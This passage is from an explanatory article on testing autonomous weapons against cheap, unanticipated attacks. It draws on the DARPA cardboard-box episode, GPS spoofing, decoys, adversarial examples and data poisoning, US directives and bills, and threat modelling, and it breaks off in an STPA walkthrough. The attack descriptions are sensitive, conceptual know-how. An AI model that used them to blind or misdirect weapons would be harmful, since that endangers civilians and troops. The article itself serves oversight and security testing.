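# Assessing the security of autonomous weapons against cheap and unexpected attacks

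## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to attack one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. One attraction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is that such weapons could keep working where an enemy has cut or degraded communications. Assessing such a weapon's security means finding out what happens when someone tries to disable it, deceive it or turn it on the wrong target, including by methods that cost almost nothing and its designers never considered. The work draws on weapons testing, computer security and machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

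A much-retold story shows how cheap such an attack can be. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran, tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) and attributes it to Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A DARPA team was developing a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching. A squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of it to supply training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which combines passages from the book with an interview with Scharre. On the seventh day the system stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win. Eight tried, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another stripped a fir tree and, in Root's words as quoted in PC Gamer's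 *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot*, "walked like a fir tree".

The details hold up fairly well. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a university magazine's summary of the book, gives yards instead of metres and rounds the training up to a week. A DARPA spokesperson, quoted in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), placed the episode in a programme called Squad X Core Technologies and described it as an early prototype test. The spokesperson added that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment. The date of the episode remains unclear. A related strand of the programme had reached the field by late 2018, when DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) described Marine squads using autonomous air and ground vehicles to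 detect threats. The evidence is one witness's account of one day with a prototype, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

The reason the trick worked will stay relevant longer than the result itself. The developers had trained the system to detect people walking. A somersaulting body produces a different pattern in the sensor data, and a box hides the body altogether. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, which occurs when a model has to interpret data unlike the data it learned from. Root pointed out that people are hard to recognize because a walking person looks different from a standing one, whereas a tank still looks like a tank when it moves. A human sentry would have found a box crossing a traffic circle odd without knowing what was in it, but six days of training on walking Marines had not prepared the software for one.

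The Marines needed no access to the code. Their box was a low-cost attack, meaning it cost far less than the weapon or mission it defeated. It was also an unanticipated attack, meaning the designers and testers had not planned for it. The Marines had six days in front of the machine. Few enemies get that long before a battle, but an enemy who faces the same weapon every day for months gets longer.

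### Degrees of autonomy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person chose. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select its own targets while a human watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator once activated. Specialists call these arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". International negotiators have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

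The boundaries are not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives and the drones hunt them down one by one, it is uncertain whether the drones are still attacking a target that a human selected. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage. For a security assessment, what a weapon can do matters at least as much as what policy allows, because a setting or a standing order may be the only limit on its autonomy.

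Autonomy is also different from AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one way to do the task. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by homing in on their emissions. It arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon long before today's machine learning was developed.

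As of late 2026, weapons that complete an attack begun by a person are well established, but reports of weapons choosing their own targets in combat are scattered and sometimes disputed. In the clearest recent case, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall on 6 July, and its wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian wire report on a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators concluded from this wreck and others that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Operators had programmed the drone to fly towards the area, and it had no components for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). These findings come from one side of the war, and the missing hardware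 by itself rules out a remote pilot but not a target fixed before launch. Ukrainian intelligence had already described another Russian drone, the V2U of February 2025, as autonomous. On the Western side, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target with the help of a map drawn by humans. American officials have not publicly confirmed developing such weapons, and Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive ones. The direction of American policy is clearer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planning for a dedicated command, proposed two months earlier, now had a timetable.

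### One drone, stage by stage

Suppose a crew launches a small winged drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles in an area fifteen kilometres away. It carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio, a warhead, and a computer running a recognition model. The crew has set the area's boundaries and programmed the drone to strike a vehicle that the model recognises with enough confidence, and otherwise to turn back when the battery runs low. The Department of Defense guidebook describes such a machine's work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Positioning is part of observing and orienting, but it deserves separate treatment here because an enemy can attack it separately.

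**Sensing.** The drone turns light and radio waves into data. The guidebook rightly counts navigation and communications receivers as sensors along with cameras, since an enemy can attack through any of them. Smoke or glare can degrade the camera's images. Jamming covers a radio or navigation signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it, which can block the crew's messages.

**Locating itself.** The enemy may prefer to attack the receiver by spoofing, sending a false signal that it accepts as real. If the receiver reports a position two kilometres east of the true one, the drone will search ground two kilometres west of the area that the crew drew. That ground may include a village. The camera, recognition model and steering can all work perfectly, and the boundary check will still pass because it uses the false position.

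**Recognising a target.** The model compares the camera's images with what it learned in training. An enemy can hide a tank, build a decoy, or make an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. According to the guidebook, small but clever changes easily disrupt or deceive machine-learning components. Long before the crew unpacks the drone, an enemy with access to the training data might also try data poisoning, which means altering that data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

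**Deciding.** The software now compares the model's confidence with the crew's threshold and takes into account the boundary and the remaining battery. Someone who can alter the software or the mission file can change this decision directly, but an attacker can also influence it from outside. The guidebook calls for testers to examine how an autonomous system manages its budgets of time, energy and computing power, which a field full of decoys can use up.

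**Acting.** The drone dives. The target may move or shoot, or a net may be in the way. A photograph in Tu.no shows a Russian drone, though a piloted one, caught in netting over a road in Druzhkivka in eastern Ukraine. If the crew notices a mistake and orders the drone to abort, jamming can block the order. What happens next depends on the drone's fallback behaviour, which is what it does when it loses its link or its position, or can no longer rely on its sensors. An enemy who knows the fallback behaviour can trigger it deliberately.

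A system's attack surface is every point through which an attacker can influence it. Testing components one at a time will not cover the whole attack surface. The guidebook warns that integrated systems can fail even when their components are "fully functioning", and that testers can overestimate a system if they give its components only ideal inputs. In the spoofing case above, for example, the fault enters at the navigation receiver, but the damage occurs at the warhead.

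### What an attack can achieve

The weapon may simply fail. It may crash, circle until its battery runs out, or fly past a tank hidden under a tarpaulin. The Marines caused this kind of failure in the DARPA system, which was supposed to detect people but missed every one of them. The weapon's owner loses the weapon and suffers whatever harm the target goes on to do. An enemy who can cause such failures cheaply and repeatedly makes the weapon useless without hurting anyone.

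An enemy may instead capture the weapon or study it. The guidebook lists the loss of national security information and of critical technology advantages among the risks of untested flaws. Ukraine's investigators examined the Russian wrecks and identified the onboard computer, an Nvidia product that Russian buyers cannot get at home but can find through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Other drones of the same type run the same model, so a weakness found in one captured drone can become a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share a design.

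The weapon can also work but strike the wrong thing. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the human operators did not mean to target, such as the village two kilometres west, a civilian lorry that the model misclassifies as an armoured carrier, or the crew's own side. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are not known to be an example. No one has reported that anybody deceived that drone, and reports say it was heading for the petrol station when it hit the wall. But the deaths do show that a small error in the last seconds of flight can kill people.

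Protecting against one of these outcomes can make another more likely. A drone that aborts its attack whenever its data are even slightly uncertain will seldom hit a village, but an enemy can defeat it by creating that uncertainty. If the drone is set to tolerate more uncertainty, it becomes harder to stop but easier to misdirect. A drone that always flies home when it cannot resolve the uncertainty may survive to be used again, or an enemy may spoof its navigation so that it lands intact in a field the enemy has chosen. An assessment that reports a single figure for "resistance to attack" therefore hides the trade-off that a commander most needs to see.

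### The missing human check

In its section on exploitable vulnerabilities, the Department of Defense guidebook notes that autonomous systems may often operate with little or no human oversight, so the operator's traditional "sanity check" on the system's information may be absent. That check works because the operator has knowledge that did not come through the attacked channel. If a pilot's instruments place the aircraft over open country but the video shows roofs, the pilot can conclude that one of them is wrong. Software can make the same comparison only if its developers thought to include it.

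That condition is hard to meet. According to the guidebook, plans for using a weapon traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because planners can rely on people to infer them. A sentry's orders, for example, would not need to say that boxes do not normally cross traffic circles. The designer of an autonomous system has to make such assumptions explicit or hope that the training data contains them, and an unanticipated attack succeeds by exploiting one that is missing. The guidebook also states that removing the operator removes an independent layer of safety and shifts much of the responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It adds that few proven test techniques yet exist for the new vulnerabilities.

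Human oversight is a limited safeguard. The guidebook notes that even with highly trained operators, the department loses millions of dollars of equipment and kills several people in accidents every year, and it lists remote, inconsistent or delayed oversight among the conditions that make safety harder. If an attacker fools a sensor, an operator who sees only that sensor's data may approve the wrong strike. Still, operators differ, so a trick that fools one crew may not fool the next, whereas identical copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake.

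### What testers mean by their words

Verification assesses how well a system meets its specification. Validation assesses whether it meets the user's operational need, in the most realistic environment that testers can arrange. Certification is an authority's formal decision, based on such evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use, and it covers only that use.

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of testing. Developmental testing takes place during design and construction, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon under realistic conditions to see whether it works in its mission. The Pentagon used to run them in sequence, but the guidebook now calls for them to overlap, so that designers learn about problems while they can still change the design.

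If the specification for DARPA's detector had required only that it find people walking, it might have passed verification on the sixth day. The seventh day's test was a crude, early attempt at validation, using a prototype against people who were trying not to be found.

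## What the rules require an assessment to show

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, roughly as the Marines did on the seventh day, after six days in front of DARPA's detector. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it would not have covered the detector.

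The Department of Defense issued the first version of *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November 2012. A 2017 edit only updated titles and references, and the present text took effect on 25 January 2023. In an annotated reading, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, presents this reissue as the first major policy update since 2012. But Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that bureaucratic timelines had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz's description seems more accurate on enemy interference. The 2012 definition of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, already listed jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a weapon fooled by an unforeseen trick has counted as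 a failure since the first version.

### Testing, interference and change

The testing rules cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever Pentagon buying route its programme takes. Each weapon must undergo verification and validation, as well as realistic developmental and operational testing. This work must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed it to do. Testers must also run repeated cyber tests and, if a weapon uses AI, show that the AI is "robust according to design requirements".

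The programme sets those design requirements itself. If they mention smoke and glare but not cardboard boxes, an AI that can be defeated with a box can still meet them. Another clause makes the armed services responsible for designing AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", but the directive does not specify how a tester would establish this resilience.

The words "realistic and practicable" are similarly open to interpretation. They sensibly mean that testers need not stage every attack anyone can imagine. Sending Marines somersaulting across 300 metres of ground proved entirely practicable, but a planner who had proposed it beforehand might well have been told that no real enemy would do it.

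The directive requires hardware and software to have safety features, cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make a weapon harder to open, copy or alter. These protections must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by "unauthorized parties". The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. This requirement is a weak protection for the drone with the spoofed receiver in the earlier example unless testers compare the drone's reported position with its true one.

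Changes made after the first round of operational testing require new tests. Testers must check that a software change has not weakened critical safety features and look for new operating states, such as a new search mode. If a change alters which states can follow which, the director of operational testing may order a new test of the whole weapon. A new enemy trick would not trigger these tests because it does not change the software, so the directive also requires the weapon's owner to monitor the operating environment and identify changes that call for more testing. For weapons that use AI, tests must confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the autonomy software to new data, a requirement that makes sense only if the original tests will miss some faults.

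### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group, but not a general class of target or a model of tank. If the drone hunting armoured vehicles were American, it would therefore count as selecting its own targets, because it attacks any armoured vehicle it finds inside a boundary. It would need senior approval twice.

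The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. Approval is needed again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that test plans cover "possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they check that testers have carried out an assessment covering those actions and that someone will monitor changes in environment, data and use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

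The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
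- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic interference, against equipment.

Defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. The exemption is understandable, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But it also covers weapons that an enemy can trigger whenever it chooses, including with cheap decoys.

An earlier approval does not cover a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those that officials reviewed. An approval therefore rests partly on a written expectation of what the enemy will do. How officials apply these rules is mostly hidden. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have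 gone through the process.

### The missing number

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. It has no maximum rate of unintended engagements, no number of attacks that a weapon must survive, and no minimum time that a red team (a group playing the enemy) must spend trying to defeat it. The tests must produce "sufficient" confidence in a "sufficiently robust" weapon. According to the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and a weapon that never fires does not meet this requirement.

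The Department of Defense directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and on standards and metrics for developmental testing. Individual programmes may have such thresholds in documents that are not public.

There are decent reasons for leaving numerical thresholds out of a general directive. Mistakes that are tolerable in a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea would be intolerable in a drone searching for vehicles near a village. A published figure could also help an enemy work out how much effort an attack needs. But if nobody writes down a threshold before the test, staff on a programme that is short of time can decide afterwards that the results were sufficient, and nothing in the directive's wording would contradict them. Setting a number for each weapon before testing begins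 would address both concerns, and the directive permits this but doesn't require it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the policy as a whole. It accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Better thresholds would address only part of that objection.

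### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. As of 8 December no revised text was publicly known, so outsiders cannot yet compare any new testing clauses with those of 2023. The department may have drafted a revision or issued one internally.

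The government argues that delay is itself dangerous. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying autonomous technology. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The new Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach its initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which broadly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

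Part of this argument is also strong on security grounds. If every software fix needs a year of approvals, an enemy who finds a weakness has a year to use it. But repairing a weapon quickly is different from fielding it quickly for the first time, and the 2023 directive already requires quick repairs. A weapon also doesn't win a cost exchange if an enemy can waste it with a decoy that costs a few dollars.

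The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, and its definition of robustness is in one respect broader than the directive's, because it covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". That would include a box crossing a traffic circle. The memorandum requires protection against suppliers as well as enemies, so that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It sets no pass marks, but it ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials must send these methods to the White House for review and will publish them only "where appropriate", so the public may not see any numbers they contain.

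Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also described an attack that engineers might overlook. American forces depend on allies for bases and for permission to fly over their territory, and an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing a host country's civilians so that the host restricts or withdraws that access. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger and how it was balancing rapid adoption against it.

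The letter gives no example of an enemy attempting this, and it predates any revised text, so it is a warning about a possible policy and not evidence against an actual one. An assessment should still include the scenario, because the enemy does not need to defeat many weapons, and a single unintended engagement in the wrong country might be enough. An average failure rate across thousands of test runs would be a poor measure of that risk.

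Existing guidance has had an uneven effect. In a Government Accountability Office survey published on 14 October, ten officials answered questions about ten AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, NPR reported. Four said that their project requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not establish that anyone broke the directive. It does suggest that requiring monitoring does not guarantee that a programme has planned for it.

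### Bills in Congress

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it or waive its reviews. Several senators have tried to put similar requirements into law. Of their bills, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697) is the most detailed on security. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee.

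Much of the bill repeats the directive. Its clauses on anti-tamper mechanisms and on resilience against adversarial attacks and spoofing use almost the same words, and compliance with them is no easier to measure. Continuous monitoring would have to detect when changes to a weapon or its surroundings call for more testing or another legal review. This duty would apply only "to the greatest extent possible", so it might require little monitoring while a weapon is out of radio contact.

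The bill's requirements for the tests themselves are more specific. Weapons would undergo cyber testing every quarter, whereas the directive only calls for repeated rounds. Test guidance would have to include a red-team assessment of whether an enemy could manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions, and tests against adaptive adversaries would have to include realistic civilian activity. The bill doesn't set a required score for these tests. It also sets no minimum length for the red-team assessment, so an afternoon of work could satisfy the clause as well as six months would.

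Its rule on lost communications comes closest to setting a pass mark. If an uncrewed weapon's link fails or degrades, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A tester can cut the link, present a new target and fail the weapon if it attacks even once.

Even this rule is ambiguous. It covers individual targets, specific groups, and "general classes or specific types" of target that an operator has not previously selected. The crew of the example drone could argue that they selected a class, armoured vehicles, before launch, so the drone may attack any tank it finds after losing its link. On a stricter reading, the drone must not attack that tank because nobody had selected it in particular. A drone that attacked the tank in a test would therefore pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

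The stricter reading would also let an enemy with a jammer stop the drone from attacking any new target. That may be worth accepting to avoid misdirected attacks, but a test report should record both the wrongful attacks that the rule prevented and the missions that it allowed the enemy to stop.

The HALO Act would narrow the directive's exemptions from senior review. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously. The bill would exempt it only if it is not *capable* of doing so. A drone that could complete an attack alone, but whose operators follow a policy of approving each strike, might escape review under the directive but would need it under the bill. The bill's wording suits a security assessment better, because an intruder who alters the software could make the weapon act in ways its designer did not intend. The bill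 would also remove the exemption for weapons defending bases, ships and crewed vehicles if their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

Other exceptions are looser. Most of the bill's requirements would not apply to systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, although a deceived identification system can mislead a human operator as well as a machine into choosing the wrong target. One exception for urgent defence applies only where death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. It covers systems that stop incoming missiles and separately lists "unmanned aircraft systems". As written, the clause could exempt the aircraft themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defences against them.

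The committee based its text largely on a different bill. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced it on the same day Schiff introduced his, and the Republican majority accepted its language into the draft of the annual defence policy act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also added substantial parts of a third bill, from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so its supporters evidently do not think the safeguards will slow adoption.

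The committee text would require supervision by human operators, ways to intervene or end an attack, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Those mechanisms would not help if an enemy jammed the link that carries the manual commands, and the Arms Control Association lists no equivalent of the HALO Act's lost-link rule. Under the testing standard, weapons should work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions and be robust enough to keep failures down. This standard follows the 2023 directive almost word for word and contains no number either. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that weapons meet it, though the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

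Two parts of the committee's proposal would still make a practical difference. The proposal would write the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer remove it by reissuing a directive. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could eventually base numerical thresholds on these records, and they could turn a near miss on one programme into a test case for another. The HALO Act provides for a similar repository.

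None of this was law by 8 December 2026. The committee finished its draft on 10 June. On 8 December its leaders released a negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described as a product of its own bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The House and Senate each released a version that day and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The June wording on autonomous weapons may therefore change. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. These weapons closely resemble the defensive systems that the directive exempts from senior review.

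### Rules outside the United States

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is broader and covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. It focuses on who is responsible for an AI system, how teams identify and manage its risks, and what evidence they keep over its lifetime. An assessor therefore has someone to question and documents to examine. Under JSP 936, as under the American directive, each project sets its own required level of performance.

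Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party and the United States is not, but the Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

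A legal review judges whether a weapon is lawful and does not measure how secure it is. Article 36 prescribes no tests or error rate, so the lawyers depend on the engineers' evidence. If the engineers tested a recognition model only on clear images of real tanks, the lawyers will have little evidence of how it responds to a lorry painted to look like one. Reviewers usually judge a weapon by the normal use they can foresee at the time, so they can consider jamming and decoys that the enemy is known to use. An attack that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the tests and the review.

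## Building the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who may attack, with what aims, knowledge, access and money. Whoever writes it decides which countermeasures count as "realistic and practicable", in the American directive's words, for a particular weapon. That choice affects all the later evidence. If testers assume an enemy with jammers, they will learn how the drone copes with jammers, but not necessarily how it copes with other attacks. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US research workshops, concluded that an argument that a system is safe or secure is useful only in its intended context, which includes the threat model.

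### Losses and entry points

It is best to list the losses to prevent before discussing attackers, because a team that begins with attackers tends to list the ones it already knows. For the imagined drone that hunts armoured vehicles, the losses might include the deaths of civilians or friendly troops, the target tank's survival, and the capture of an intact drone. Senator Gallego's letter adds the loss of an ally's bases, which is a reason to involve commanders, lawyers and diplomats as well as engineers.

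Next, the team maps the attack surface. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), assigns this job to a working group, which must produce a diagram and revise it as the system changes. Beyond the weapon itself, the manual's checklist covers parts suppliers, cloud services, the radio spectrum and the tools contractors use to write software. For machine learning, it lists poisoned training data and attempts to extract the model. The department's earlier *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) adds maintenance laptops and USB ports. The drone's attack surface would also include the tablet that loads its mission file.

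No entry on the cyber checklist explicitly covers an object placed in front of a camera. This is understandable in a manual about cyber testing, and the survivability manual does require planners to consider how enemy countermeasures affect an offensive weapon. But if one group handles cyber attacks and another handles the warhead's effects, each may assume that a lorry painted to look like a tank is the other group's responsibility. One precaution is to go through each stage of the drone's operation, from sensing to the final dive, and list everything outside the drone that could change the result, including a tarpaulin as well as the radio link.

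### Describing the attackers

The Department of War manual asks for an adversary's capability, opportunity and motive. It helps to split capability into knowledge and money, since an attacker may have plenty of one and almost none of the other. For the imagined drone, a team might write the following profiles, all of them invented:

| Attacker | Aim | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
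| Tank crew in the search area | Survive | Has watched similar drones attack | Whatever the camera sees | A few hundred dollars |
| Electronic-warfare unit | Keep drones out of its sector | Has recorded signals and perhaps examined a wreck | Radio and satellite navigation | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Intelligence service | Disable or misdirect the whole fleet | Stolen designs, captured drones | Suppliers, software, training data | Millions of dollars and several years |
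| Disloyal technician | Money or revenge | Knows the maintenance routine | The drone itself | Almost nothing |
| Group seeking an incident | Make the drone kill civilians | Knows roughly what it attacks | The scene around a target | A few thousand dollars |

The tank crew wants the drone to overlook a real tank in its camera images, while the group seeking an incident wants it to detect a tank where there is none. A test that measures only missed targets would give no information about the group's chances of success.

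The column on attackers' knowledge goes out of date fastest. Once a drone comes down in enemy territory, specialists can study it and send every tank crew a page of instructions. A soldier may then need only five minutes to copy a trick that a laboratory took a year to find. The team should therefore describe each attacker twice, before and after the first capture, and test against the better-informed version unless it has good reason to think no drone will be lost.

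### How official threat documents shape the tests

American test planning relies heavily on intelligence. Under the guidance in the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a programme uses a threat assessment to set the scope of a realistic test environment. It must also plan how to demonstrate performance against the threats and countermeasures in a document validated by an intelligence organisation, usually a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. According to *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)* on AcqNotes, a reference site on Pentagon purchasing, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates these reports for programmes in the top categories, and the armed service or agency concerned validates the rest. Outside validation makes it harder for a programme office to choose an enemy that its weapon can beat.

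Threat documents can be out of date by the time they are used. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from a committee that advises the defence secretary, found a growing gap between the threats that programmes use to set requirements and those that testers use years later. Detailed copies of enemy systems often take years to develop. GAO's *Further Collaboration with the Intelligence Community Would Help MDA Keep Pace* (2019), a summary from Congress's audit agency, reported that the Missile Defense Agency had relied on some outdated threat information, which put its weapons' performance at risk.

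The Defense Science Board recommended permanent threat teams to reassess the enemy throughout a programme. It also suggested basing requirements partly on physics, because physical limits change more slowly than an enemy's software or sensors. Someone testing the drone could ask how far any covering can change a tank's outline or heat signature, without waiting for a report that the enemy has one. The board accepted that predictions of future threats will never be fully accurate.

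Improvised methods pose a harder problem than age. An intelligence agency can look for a jammer's factory, crew and emissions, but a cardboard box gives it little to look for. The enemy may also invent a trick only after meeting the weapon, in which case no earlier report could have described it. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that there is no data on how adversaries will behave in future conflicts, and that adversaries conceal and mislead.

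The Pentagon has faced this difficulty before. According to GAO's *Improvised Threats* (2018), it set up a separate organisation in 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq, to coordinate its work against improvised explosive devices. In 2016 it renamed the organisation to cover improvised threats in general. That it needed a separate organisation suggests the ordinary channels were inadequate, although roadside bombs are a much larger problem than tricks against one type of drone.

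Current rules let testers go beyond the validated list. The Department of Defense survivability manual tells them to consider "categories or families of threats" when details of a specific threat are missing. One such family could be objects that hide a vehicle's outline, even if no intelligence report has mentioned boxes. The Department of War manual states that risk assessments should "inform, and not limit, future testing". It requires cyber tests to account for the enemy's most likely actions as well as the most dangerous ones, and it forbids testers to leave out a component because they know it will fail. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has described threat specialists working with testers of an armoured combat system to find gaps in coverage. It is hard to tell from outside how often programmes use this freedom, since most threat reports and detailed test plans are not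 public.

### What taxonomies of attacks add

Academic research is another source of candidate attacks. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that examined whether an attack on a vehicle's deep-learning software made the whole vehicle fail. It classified the papers under 12 main headings, including the system under attack and the result for the vehicle.

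The most useful distinction Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues draw is between fooling a model and causing a failure. A model-level attack makes the software misread its input, but the vehicle may still behave acceptably. They cite earlier work in which many successful model-level attacks did not affect the vehicle's behaviour, largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical facts such as how fast a car can brake or steer and where its sensors sit. A painted pattern might likewise fool the drone's model in one photograph but stop working as the drone dives and the view changes. Testers therefore need to follow each attack from the altered object, through the camera image and the model's mistake, to what the drone does.

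The taxonomy could mislead a weapons tester who used it as a checklist, though. Most of the research behind it concerns civilian vehicles, where overlooking an obstacle causes an obvious crash, but a drone that overlooks a tank flies on, and its owner may never learn that anything went wrong. The taxonomy covers only attacks that work through deep-learning components, so it leaves out plain jamming of the drone's radio. Publication also favours attacks that teach computer scientists something new over simple ones such as hiding under a box. The absence of papers under a heading is therefore almost no evidence about whether soldiers can carry out the attack.

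### Working backwards from a loss

Intelligence reports and taxonomies list known attacks, whereas analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start from the losses and work out how the system's own commands could cause them. Engineers use STPA mainly for safety, but the Department of Defense guidebook also recommends it for finding weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Its four steps might go as follows for the imagined drone.

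1. The analysts define the losses and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses. One loss is the death of villagers. A corresponding hazard is that the drone dives while it is outside the area the crew drew.
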